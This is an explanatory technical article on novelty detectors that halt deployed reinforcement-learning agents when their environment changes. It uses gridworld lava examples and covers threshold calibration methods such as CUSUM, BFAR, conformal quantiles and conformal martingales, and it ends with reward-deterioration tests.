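# Novelty detection for halting deployed reinforcement-learning agents

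## Why a trained agent needs a novelty detector

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, steer robots and regulate the heating of buildings. Training usually ends before the agent is deployed. After that, the agent keeps doing what it learned, even when its surroundings change and the learned behaviour becomes useless or dangerous. A novelty detector is a second program that runs beside the agent, compares its current experience with its experience in training, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. A person or an automatic safeguard can then stop the agent.

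### The agent and its gridworld

Much of the research takes place in gridworlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) likens to a chessboard. The agent occupies one cell at a time and moves to neighbouring cells. In DoorKey, a standard task in the MiniGrid collection, a wall divides a grid of, for example, eight cells by eight into two rooms. The agent starts in the left room and has to pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and walk to a goal square in the right room.

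The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives, such as a picture of the cells in front of it. At each step the agent takes one action (turn, go forward, pick up, open), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the next state. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In this gridworld the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, which is called a sparse reward.

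The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, writes the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

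where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal that the agent reaches on the twentieth step contributes $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83. A quick route therefore beats a slow one. The standard theory also assumes that the environment is stationary: the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of results.

Now suppose that, after training, lava covers two cells on the straight line between the door and the goal. As in MiniGrid, stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has never encountered lava. It still fetches the key and opens the door, since that half of the task hasn't changed, and then most likely walks into the lava. It does the same in the next episode.

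### Why the policy keeps going

A policy produces an action for every input. If a neural network computes the policy, it processes a picture with unfamiliar orange cells the same way as any other picture, and some action still gets the highest number. No output means "unfamiliar" unless a designer added one. Because training is over, failure does not change the network. Balloch gives two well-known cases from games in which the program did not adapt. A human player, MaNa, found a strategy that the StarCraft program AlphaStar could not counter, and researchers found one that beat the Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15.

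Even a small change in the environment can degrade a trained agent's performance. Leike and colleagues built a lava world in which a bridge crosses a lake of lava, and after training they moved the bridge by a single cell. They tested two learning algorithms of the time, and both struggled to reach the best possible return in this group of tasks. One reason is that the training objective ignores risk. As long as nothing moves, a route along the edge of the lava scores as well as a safer route of the same length. Modest sensor noise also degraded a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In benchmark results reproduced in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the policy's average return fell from 5751 to 901 when testers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations.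 Noise with the same standard deviation on its actions reduced the return only to 3790, although the two disturbances may not be equally severe.

Training an agent on many different environments makes fewer situations new to it, which helps but does not prevent every failure. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in five-by-five gridworlds with one lava cell and one goal, then tested them on unseen layouts. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. Agents using a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, still walked into lava after training on 1,000 layouts. This was an easier test than the key-and-door example, because the agents had met lava in training and only its position was new.

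Two additions reduced the deaths considerably: averaging nine separately trained networks, and a classifier that blocked actions it rated as catastrophic. But the classifier learned from labelled catastrophes, so it offers little protection against a danger that never occurred in training. It also prevented some successes, probably by blocking safe moves. In CoinRun, a harder jumping game, averaging did not help significantly. However, disagreement among five networks helped predict whether the agent was about to fall into lava, and Kenton and colleagues proposed using it to call for human help, which amounts to a basic detector.

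Robustness to one kind of change also does not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues compare methods for learning from camera images on simulated tasks with a robotic hand. One method, PIE-G, succeeded in roughly 86% of attempts in training, but in 60% under strong changes of colour and 16% under strong changes of camera position. More variety in training could presumably close that gap. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. Training against every novelty requires someone to list and generate the novelties first, and the troublesome ones are those that nobody listed.

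### What counts as novel

Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a sudden, lasting and unanticipated change in observations or in the environment's transitions that occurs after training. An anomaly, in the wide sense, is any departure from nominal experience (experience of the environment as it was in training), so it need not last. One garbled camera frame is therefore an anomaly but not a novelty, unlike lava that appears and stays. A third common term, out-of-distribution (OOD), describes data unlike the data on which the agent or the detector was trained.

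*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) notes that researchers often treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and anomaly detection as the same thing. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran et al., 2025) also finds no consensus on usage, and proposes a definition based on single transitions. A transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. In practice, the paper's detector looks for transitions that were improbable in training. The definition covers both an altered environment and an unaltered one in which the agent strays into a state it rarely visited while learning.

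The difference matters when counting a detector's mistakes. Suppose the agent in the gridworld wanders into a corner that it saw only twice in training, and the alarm sounds. Prashant and colleagues would count this as a correct detection, but under the definition of Zollicoffer and colleagues the alarm is false because nothing has changed. Both definitions have some merit for halting. The policy may well be poor in that corner, so stopping there could be prudent, but an operator who looks for the cause will find the environment unchanged.

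A third definition, from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), counts a change as novelty only if it leaves the task the same but breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work. The paper studies terminal agents, which carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Balloch also includes changes without such consequences and calls them nuisance novelties. For example, repainting the gridworld's walls doesn't change the best route. A detector that compares current experience with training will often react to new paint as readily as to lava, so detecting an unusual observation doesn't establish whether the policy still works.

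### Four kinds of change

Wibowo and colleagues offer a way to locate a change. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Each factor describes a separate mechanism, and a shift is a change in at least one mechanism. For detection, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

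| What changes | Example in the gridworld | When it can first be observed |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors | A smear on the lens hides part of the view | Usually at once |
| The appearance of things | The walls turn from grey to red | When a wall comes into view |
| How actions take effect | The command to turn left turns the agent right | When the agent next turns left |
| The environment's dynamics | The yellow key no longer opens the yellow door | When the agent tries the key |

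A sensor fault alters $p(o \mid s)$, which describes how the state produces the agent's observation. Wibowo and colleagues assign fixed colours and textures to the starting state, $p(s)$. Changes in the effect of actions and changes in dynamics both fall under $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and can look alike to the agent, but they need different repairs because the first arise in the machine and the second in the world around it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, therefore simulates a stuck actuator separately from a change in the physics. The two remaining factors cover changes in how hardware executes the policy, such as reduced numerical precision, and in how the environment assigns rewards. Zollicoffer and colleagues' definition of novelty includes neither.

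Nasvytis and colleagues use a coarser division between sensory anomalies, which change the observation but not the dynamics, and semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. A real change can be both. The lava in the second room looks new and also behaves like nothing in training. It is fairly easy to detect because the orange cells come into view before the agent steps on them. *NovGrid* (2022), a tool that injects novelties into MiniGrid after training, includes harder cases. One of them, DoorKeyChange, changes which key opens the door but not how any object looks, so the change can't be detected from any single image.

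Sensor faults can be hidden too. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left side with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera's image is reversed. The camera reports "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so a detector that only counts observations cannot detect the change until the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

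Change within an episode is not by itself a novelty. If obstacles in the grid advance one cell per step by a fixed rule, every image differs from the one before, but the environment is still nominal. A novelty occurs when the rule changes, for example when the obstacles begin to jump two cells. A detector therefore needs a record of which images normally follow which, and not just a set of familiar images.

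### From signal to halt

All of the detectors follow the same steps. Each starts from a signal available while the agent runs, which can be the agent's rewards, observations, or transitions, or the internal state of a learned world model. At each time step, the detector uses the signal to compute a novelty score, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence of change. It compares the score with a threshold, which its designers usually set from scores recorded in the nominal environment. A score above the threshold, or a run of high scores, raises an alarm, which triggers a halt that ends the policy's control of the system.

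In the gridworld, a small model might predict the next picture from the current picture and the chosen action. The signal is the pair of predicted and actual pictures, and the score is the number of cells in which they differ. If the score never exceeded 1 in the nominal environment and the threshold is 3, a view with four unexpected lava cells sets off the alarm before the agent reaches the lava.

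Three measures describe how well such a detector works. One is the false alarm rate, which is how often the alarm sounds in the nominal environment. For example, 5 alarms in 1,000 nominal steps is a rate of 0.5% per step. The unit matters because a low rate per step can be a high rate per episode. If false alarms occur independently, 0.5% per step means that about 39% of 100-step episodes contain at least one, and few operators would tolerate a machine that stops needlessly that often.

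Detection delay is the number of steps between when the novelty can first be observed and when the alarm sounds. If lava comes into view at step 40 and the alarm sounds at step 46, the delay is 6. Whether 6 is good depends on how far away the danger is. Kenton and colleagues point out that in CoinRun an agent can no longer be saved once it has jumped towards the lava, several steps before it lands. Studies also start the count at different points. Mittag and colleagues count from the step at which they inject the fault, and if a detector never fires, they record the last step of the episode as the detection step. In a full run of 500 steps with the fault at step 166, a complete miss is therefore averaged in as a delay of 333 steps.

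The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one. If two novel steps score 3 and 5 and two nominal steps score 2 and 4, the novel step scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that scores steps at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that separates novel from nominal steps perfectly gets 1. Because AUROC needs no threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors, but a high value does not guarantee a tolerable false alarm rate or an early alarm.

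### Halting or adapting

An agent can respond to a novelty either by halting or by adapting online, which means it resumes learning while it works and adjusts its policy to the new conditions. Zollicoffer and colleagues recommend halting where continued operation could do harm, as with robots near people or programs that handle money. An operator then works out how to retrain the agent. Prashant and colleagues also say that the purpose of detecting a changed environment is to halt the agent. Halting can take a mild form, as when the self-driving car described by Nasvytis and colleagues parks at the roadside.

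*Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents will inevitably meet situations for which their policy is inadequate, so an agent with a usable reward signal should never stop learning unless it has nothing left to learn, like a draughts program that has solved the game. Balloch cautions against relying on retraining alone, because the data from the changed environment often come from a system that kept running badly in it. Learning during deployment can also overwrite old skills, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting, and the agent needs many attempts, some of them bad.

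Two opposite novelties show when an agent should halt and when it should adapt. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) uses a maze with lava along the side nearest the goal. In one version, deadly lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut. The old policy still works, so halting would gain nothing, and an agent that fails to adapt only takes a longer route. In Balloch's account of these experiments, the world-model agent DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. In the other version, harmless lava becomes deadly, and the old route now destroys the agent. An agent that adapts by trial and error has to step into the lava to learn this. In simulation, that only ends an episode, but it may destroy a physical machine, so halting before the first step is worth far more there than recovering quickly afterwards.

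Zollicoffer and colleagues hold that an agent must detect novelty before it can either halt or adapt. Balloch disagrees about adaptation, and rightly, since an agent that never stops learning can adjust to a change without detecting it. Many adaptive systems still use a detector. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot controller that watches for change by comparing its world model's predictions with what then happens. This method rests on the explicit assumption that where the model predicts badly, the policy is probably unreliable too, because both learned from the same data. If that assumption fails and the detector raises a false alarm, an adapting agent does some unnecessary learning, while a halting system stops work unnecessarily. If a halting system's detector misses a real change, the old policy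 stays in control.

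## Turning a running score into an alarm

A low per-step false alarm rate adds up over a long episode. If each step has an independent 0.01 probability of a false alarm, only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of nominal 500-step episodes finish without one, and the detector needlessly halts the rest.

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. If each of $k$ independent tests has a false alarm probability of $\alpha$, the probability of at least one false alarm is

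$$\alpha_0 = 1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

To keep $\alpha_0$ at 5% over 500 steps, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.0001 per step. Finding a threshold that strict takes a lot of data, because only about one nominal score in 10,000 should exceed it.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

The false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per episode, because consecutive scores are rarely independent. In an extreme case, a score might change only once every 50 steps, perhaps because it depends on which room the agent is in. An episode of 500 steps then contains 10 separate chances of a false alarm instead of 500. With the same rate of 0.01 per step, the detector halts $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of nominal episodes.

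The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests, which here gives 0.05/500 = 0.0001 per step. It is valid however the tests are correlated, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. But Greenberg and Mannor call it extremely conservative in practice. In the example with blocks of 50 steps, it would halt only 0.1% of nominal episodes when the designers were willing to accept 5%. The threshold would be higher than necessary, which would delay real alarms.

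Some detectors wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. Three independent scores that each have a 0.01 chance of being high will all be high one time in a million. But if scores come in blocks of 50 identical values, waiting for three gives almost no protection against false alarms, since a high score that appears by chance stays high for 50 steps.

### Adding up small deviations

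A change may raise every score a little without making any single score extreme. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such deviations. Its running total $g$ starts at 0 and changes at each step by the rule

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the current score, $v$ is the mean score in the nominal environment, and $k$ is the slack, an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. In the run below, the nominal mean is 1, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 5, so the rule subtracts 1.5 from every score. At step 5 the environment changes, and the mean score rises to 2.5.

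| Step | Environment | Score | Score minus 1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Nominal | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Nominal | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Nominal | 0.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | Changed | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | Changed | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 | Changed | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | Changed | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 9 | Changed | 2.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Changed | 2.7 | 1.2 | 6.0 (alarm) |

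The alarm sounds at step 10, a delay of 5 steps, although no single score exceeds 2.8. The total never falls below 0, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative balance that later evidence would first have to cancel.

After the change, the total grows by 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1 per step on average. A slack of 1 would halve this growth and roughly double the delay. With a slack above 1.5, the total would tend to shrink even after the change, and the test would probably miss it. With no slack, nominal deviations would average zero and the total would often cross the threshold by chance. Greenberg and Mannor consider it a drawback of CUSUM that users must decide in advance what size of change to look for.

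Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms much rarer. If nominal scores are independent and very large ones are rare, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold. The higher threshold is a good choice if the agent can safely take a few more steps, but not if it is two steps from lava.

CUSUM is better suited to detecting lasting shifts than single outliers. One garbled camera frame with a score of 5 adds 3.5 to the total, and nominal scores then remove about 0.5 per step, so the effect is gone after about seven steps. This prevents a false alarm if the reading was faulty, but it can also miss a single high score that signals immediate danger. A large enough faulty reading can still cause a false alarm, since a score of 7 would add 5.5 and set off the alarm alone.

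Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used CUSUM to turn a model's prediction errors into alarms on simulated control tasks. They set the threshold to 0.01 and the slack to 0.0018, values that depend on the scale of those errors. In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, a CUSUM detector did no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.495 over nine kinds of fault. It wasn't the best detector even for gradual drift in the dynamics, which should suit CUSUM. This result covers one environment and one choice of input. The poor performance may be partly because the scores also rose in episodes without any fault, where a step from the last two thirds of an episode outscored an earlier step with a probability of about 0.64.

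### Calibrating on whole episodes

The standard ways of choosing a CUSUM threshold assume that nominal scores are independent and have the same distribution. An agent's scores violate both assumptions. Each action affects the next state, so consecutive scores are correlated, and the distribution of scores differs between stages of a task. In the key-and-door gridworld, a prediction model might make larger errors when the door opens than when the agent crosses an empty room.

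Greenberg and Mannor measured these effects in 10,000 episodes of HalfCheetah, each 1,000 steps long. Rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and their variance and correlations changed during the episode. In Pendulum, where a controller keeps a pole upright, the variance at one step could be 100,000 times the variance at another.

Correlation between scores makes false alarms more frequent for CUSUM, which sums deviations, although a threshold on single scores then has fewer separate chances of a false alarm. The sum of ten independent deviations, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the ten deviations are identical, the sum's standard deviation is 10. A run of slightly high scores with the same harmless cause can therefore push the sum over a threshold that would be safe for independent scores.

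Designers can correct scores for the stage of the episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) calculates how many standard deviations each score lies from its nominal mean, using the mean and standard deviation for that timestep, and then averages the last 20 results. In tests with medium-severity faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, and the timestep correction raised it by 0.009. The correction accounts for the changing distribution but does not remove the correlation, and a longer average reacts more slowly.

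Greenberg and Mannor's method, BFAR (bootstrap for false alarm rate control), deals with both problems. A bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by drawing repeatedly from recorded data. BFAR draws whole episodes, and it works with p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. It has four steps:

1. Draw nominal episodes at random from the recordings, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run.
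2. Carry out every test that the detector would carry out during such a run, and keep the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain a collection of smallest p-values.
4. For a 5% false alarm rate per run, set the threshold at the value below which 5% of the collection lies.

In deployment, the alarm sounds as soon as any test gives a p-value below this threshold. BFAR copies whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within them, so it only has to assume that different episodes are independent and follow the same distribution. It also accounts for the overlap between tests. In HalfCheetah, the detector ran two tests 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, one looking back over 5 episodes and the other over 50, for a total of 4,000 tests per run. With a Bonferroni correction, a test would need a p-value below 0.0000125 to raise the alarm.

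BFAR kept the false-alarm rate close to its 5% target for every test Greenberg and Mannor tried. The target applied to a run of 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and 30 each in Pendulum and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. They measured the rate on nominal episodes not used for calibration. However, each rate came from 100 runs, so chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The experiment could have detected a rate of 15%, but it could not reliably distinguish 5% from 7%.

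Calibration took only about half an hour per environment and statistic on one processor core, and 300 recorded episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably in HalfCheetah. However, calibration can produce a threshold that never triggers the alarm. If the detector estimates each p-value from 999 random draws, the smallest possible value is 0.001. When more than 5% of the artificial runs reach that minimum, the threshold also becomes 0.001, and no later p-value can fall below it. BFAR's code checks for this and gives a warning.

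Greenberg and Mannor built BFAR for reward statistics, but it accepts any score recorded in episodes. It assumes that episodes have equal length, so designers would have to adapt it to a gridworld where an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. It also assumes that episodes are independent, which can be false if, for example, a robot's motors warm up over a working day.

### Conformal calibration

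Conformal calibration sets a threshold by ranking scores. Suppose designers record 19 nominal episodes and note the highest score in each. If a new nominal episode comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 1/20 chance of being the largest. Setting the threshold at the largest of the 19 recorded scores therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5% per episode. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold this way, using 19 successful attempts at each task.

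For $n$ recorded episodes and a permitted rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the maximum at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 99 episodes and a rate of 5%, that is the 95th. The argument works for any score distribution and requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the recorded and new episodes is equally probable.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete trajectories because the steps within a trajectory are not independent samples. This bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful trajectory. Each trajectory contributes only its maximum score, so the bound holds regardless of how many steps there are or how they are correlated.

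The "+1" in the formula is easy to overlook, but omitting it raises the false alarm rate. With 20 recorded episodes, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th smallest maximum, and a new nominal episode exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The correct formula selects the 20th, which reduces the probability to 4.8%. The error shrinks as the number of episodes grows. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile and so describes its false alarm level as approximate.

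Even the corrected rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have recorded, so the rate for one particular set can be higher. With 19 episodes, there is about a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the threshold is so low that more than 10% of nominal episodes exceed it. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

A constant threshold can also be insensitive. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls it simple but conservative, because the most difficult moment of a normal episode determines the threshold for every other moment. The alternative is a threshold that varies with time. *Foresight* (2026), a detector for long robotic tasks, uses

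$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean nominal score at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ describes how much scores vary at that step. To find $\hat{q}$, the method takes each calibration episode's largest deviation from the mean, measured in units of $\sigma_t$, and applies the quantile rule to these numbers. Suppose the mean score is 0.5 in the gridworld's empty room and 4 at the door, with $\sigma_t = 0.5$ in both places and $\hat{q} = 3$. The threshold is then 2 in the room and 5.5 at the door. A score of 3 in the empty room raises the alarm, which a constant threshold of 5.5 would not do. This works only if the agent reaches the door at about the same step in every episode.

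*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) estimates the normal profile from one group of episodes and the width of the band from another. Using the same episodes for both would make the band too narrow, because episodes lie closer to a mean computed from them than new episodes do.

### Where the conformal guarantee weakens

Many of these detectors are calibrated only on successful episodes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) takes this approach, so it controls the rate at which its detector marks successes as failures. The guarantee does not cover episodes in which the robot fails on its own in an unchanged environment.

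Calibrating on single steps gives a weaker guarantee than calibrating on whole episodes. For example, the conformal transition detector of Prashant and colleagues takes its calibration scores from consecutive steps of a run, and the correlation between those steps undermines exchangeability. Even if exchangeability held, the guaranteed false-alarm rate would apply to each step, so the chance of a false alarm would still grow with the number of steps. False alarms also accumulate across episodes. At a rate of 5% per episode, operators should expect about five needless halts in 100 episodes.

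The guarantee also lapses if the agent takes on a new task, because designers can't record calibration episodes for tasks they don't yet have. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that score profiles on successful attempts looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging but was observed only on particular robots and tasks. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights calibration scores unequally and derives a false alarm bound for series that are not exchangeable. Adaptation is risky here, though, because a detector that keeps updating its definition of normal behaviour with recent scores will gradually come to treat a lasting novelty as normal.

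### Guarantees for continuous operation

A detector that runs for months needs a guarantee that holds beyond the end of an episode, which conformal test martingales provide. At each step, the method ranks the new score among all scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value, with unusually high scores giving small p-values. If nothing has changed and the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

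The method then keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by a function of the p-value, such as $f(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. The function averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the product does not grow on average in the nominal environment. If each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, a theorem by Jean Ville implies that the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 in that environment, however long the stream is monitored. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that uses this kind of product to raise its alarm.

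The drawback is that the account responds slowly to late changes. Three p-values of 0.01 at the very start would take it to 125, past the alarm threshold of 100. But during nominal operation the account typically shrinks by about 18% per step, while rare large gains keep its average constant. After 1,000 nominal steps it is so close to zero that it would need about 123 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to reach the threshold.

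Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by opening a new account at every step and combining all the accounts with fixed weights. If the weights add up to at most 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation where the mean of the scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations, their method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the older method.

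If every account has a weight of 1, the method instead controls the average run length, the average number of steps before a false alarm. Designers traditionally control the same quantity with CUSUM, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct a conformal version of that test. A long average run length can hide frequent early false alarms. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm at step 1 half the time, and at step 20,000 otherwise, has an average run length of about 10,000. Their procedure prevents this by also limiting the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ steps to at most $m$ divided by the chosen run length. For a run length of 10,000, the probability within 500 steps is at most 5%, the target from the opening example.

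In theory, the delay for long run lengths is about the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. If the mean of a normally distributed score rises by 1.2 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.72, so the delay is about 13 steps for a run length of 10,000 and about 16 steps for a run length of 100,000.

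These results assume independent observations, so they don't carry over to the steps within an episode. A designer could feed the method one number per episode, such as the episode's highest score, but then the alarm could come only after the episode ends. An episode-level conformal threshold can stop an agent before it walks into lava, while a martingale across episodes could reveal slower changes.

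### The dispute over tuned thresholds

Designers who have examples of novelties can choose the threshold that detects them best. But they can't list every novelty in advance, which is also the objection to training on known ones. A threshold chosen to detect lava may be useless for detecting a key that no longer opens the door. *Robot-WATCHDOG* calibrates on nominal episodes, without failure data or manual tuning for each task.

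A common benchmark measure has the same problem. It is the share of nominal scores that exceed the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of anomalous scores. In Mittag and colleagues' LunarLander benchmark, the best detector by this measure was a dynamics model called PEDM, which still raised false alarms on 38% of nominal steps. An operator also couldn't set this threshold before deployment, because it depends on scores from faults that haven't happened yet.

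Calibration on nominal data fixes only the false alarm rate, so a calibrated detector can still catch a fault late or miss it entirely. In the same benchmark, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on a separate set of nominal transitions. When the testers scaled the agent's movements, PEDM ranked faulty steps above nominal ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.927, but its alarm came after 297 steps on average out of a possible 334. In Pendulum, Greenberg and Mannor calibrated a test of the mean reward to a 5% false alarm rate, and it detected nothing even when the cost of each action tripled.

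Nominal calibration doesn't remove assumptions about the change either. The choice of CUSUM's slack depends on a guess about the change's size, and the length of an averaging window on a guess about its speed. Greenberg and Mannor hedge by running a short and a long window together, which requires a stricter threshold for each. Choosing the score also involves a guess. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a score preserves all the information about a change only if it is equivalent to the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which nobody can compute for an unknown novelty. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid a tuned threshold by comparing KL divergences inside a world model, but whether their rule detects a change still depends on whether the change affects the model's predictions.

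For a system that halts, it is sounder to set the threshold on nominal episodes and use known novelties to measure the resulting delay. If the delay is too long, the designers can look for a better score or accept more false alarms. The test novelties should not be chosen to make the detector look good. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew fixed the severity of every fault before seeing any detector's results, because choosing them afterwards would have biased the comparison.

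## Testing rewards for deterioration

A policy that no longer works usually earns less reward, so the simplest signal to monitor is the reward itself. Salkham and Cahill used a moving average of rewards to detect changes in traffic control, according to *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A plain average wastes information because it gives the most erratic steps of an episode as much weight as the most regular ones. *Drift Detection in Episodic Data* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020), the first version of the paper that introduced BFAR, proposed a test that gives the regular steps more weight.

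### Weighting the steps of an episode

The test treats the $T$ rewards of one episode as a single vector. Designers use recorded nominal episodes to estimate the vector's mean $\mu_0$, which holds the average reward at each step, and its $T \times T$ covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of the reward at each step, and the other entries show how strongly the rewards at two different steps vary together. Because the policy no longer changes, both estimates should stay valid as long as the environment stays the same.

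The detector then reduces the recent rewards $X$ to one weighted sum:

$$s = W \cdot X, \qquad W = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\Sigma$ repeats $\Sigma_0$ once for each episode in the window. Each weight is therefore the sum of one column of the inverse covariance matrix. If $s$ falls below a threshold calibrated with BFAR, the detector declares a deterioration. The window may end mid-episode, so if rewards arrive at every step, the detector can raise the alarm before the episode ends.

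Suppose an episode has only two steps, with independent rewards whose variances are 1 and 9. The inverse covariance matrix has 1 and 1/9 on its diagonal, and these are also the weights. A fall of 1 is a full standard deviation in the first reward but only a third of one in the second, where it could easily be chance. Greenberg and Mannor likewise explain in the slides of their conference talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL* (2021), that steps with small variance are more informative.

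If both rewards fall by 1, the plain sum falls by 2, which is 0.63 times its standard deviation of 3.16. The weighted sum falls by 1.11, which is 1.05 times its standard deviation. Over nine episodes, both ratios triple. If the rewards are normally distributed and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the plain sum then has about a 60% chance of detecting the change, and the weighted sum has about a 94% chance.

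Correlation between the rewards also changes the weights. If the two rewards have a covariance of 1, the second weight drops to 0. With a covariance of 1.5, the weights are 1.11 and −0.07, so a high second reward counts slightly as evidence of deterioration. This is because an unusually high second reward suggests that chance raised the first one too, and the negative weight partly corrects for that.

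### When the weighted sum is the best test

In Greenberg and Mannor's main model of change, uniform degradation, the mean reward at every step falls by the same amount $\epsilon$, while the covariance matrix stays the same. They prove that if the rewards are jointly normal and the covariance matrix is invertible, no test with the same false alarm rate is more likely to detect this change than a threshold on $s$. They call this the uniform degradation test.

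The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which establishes that the best way to decide between two hypotheses is to compare how probable each makes the data. For a fall of size $\epsilon$, twice the logarithm of that ratio is

$$2\epsilon\, W \cdot (X-\mu) + \epsilon^2\, \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

This expression depends on the data only through $W \cdot X$, so the same statistic is best for every $\epsilon$. Unlike with CUSUM, designers don't have to guess the size of the fall.

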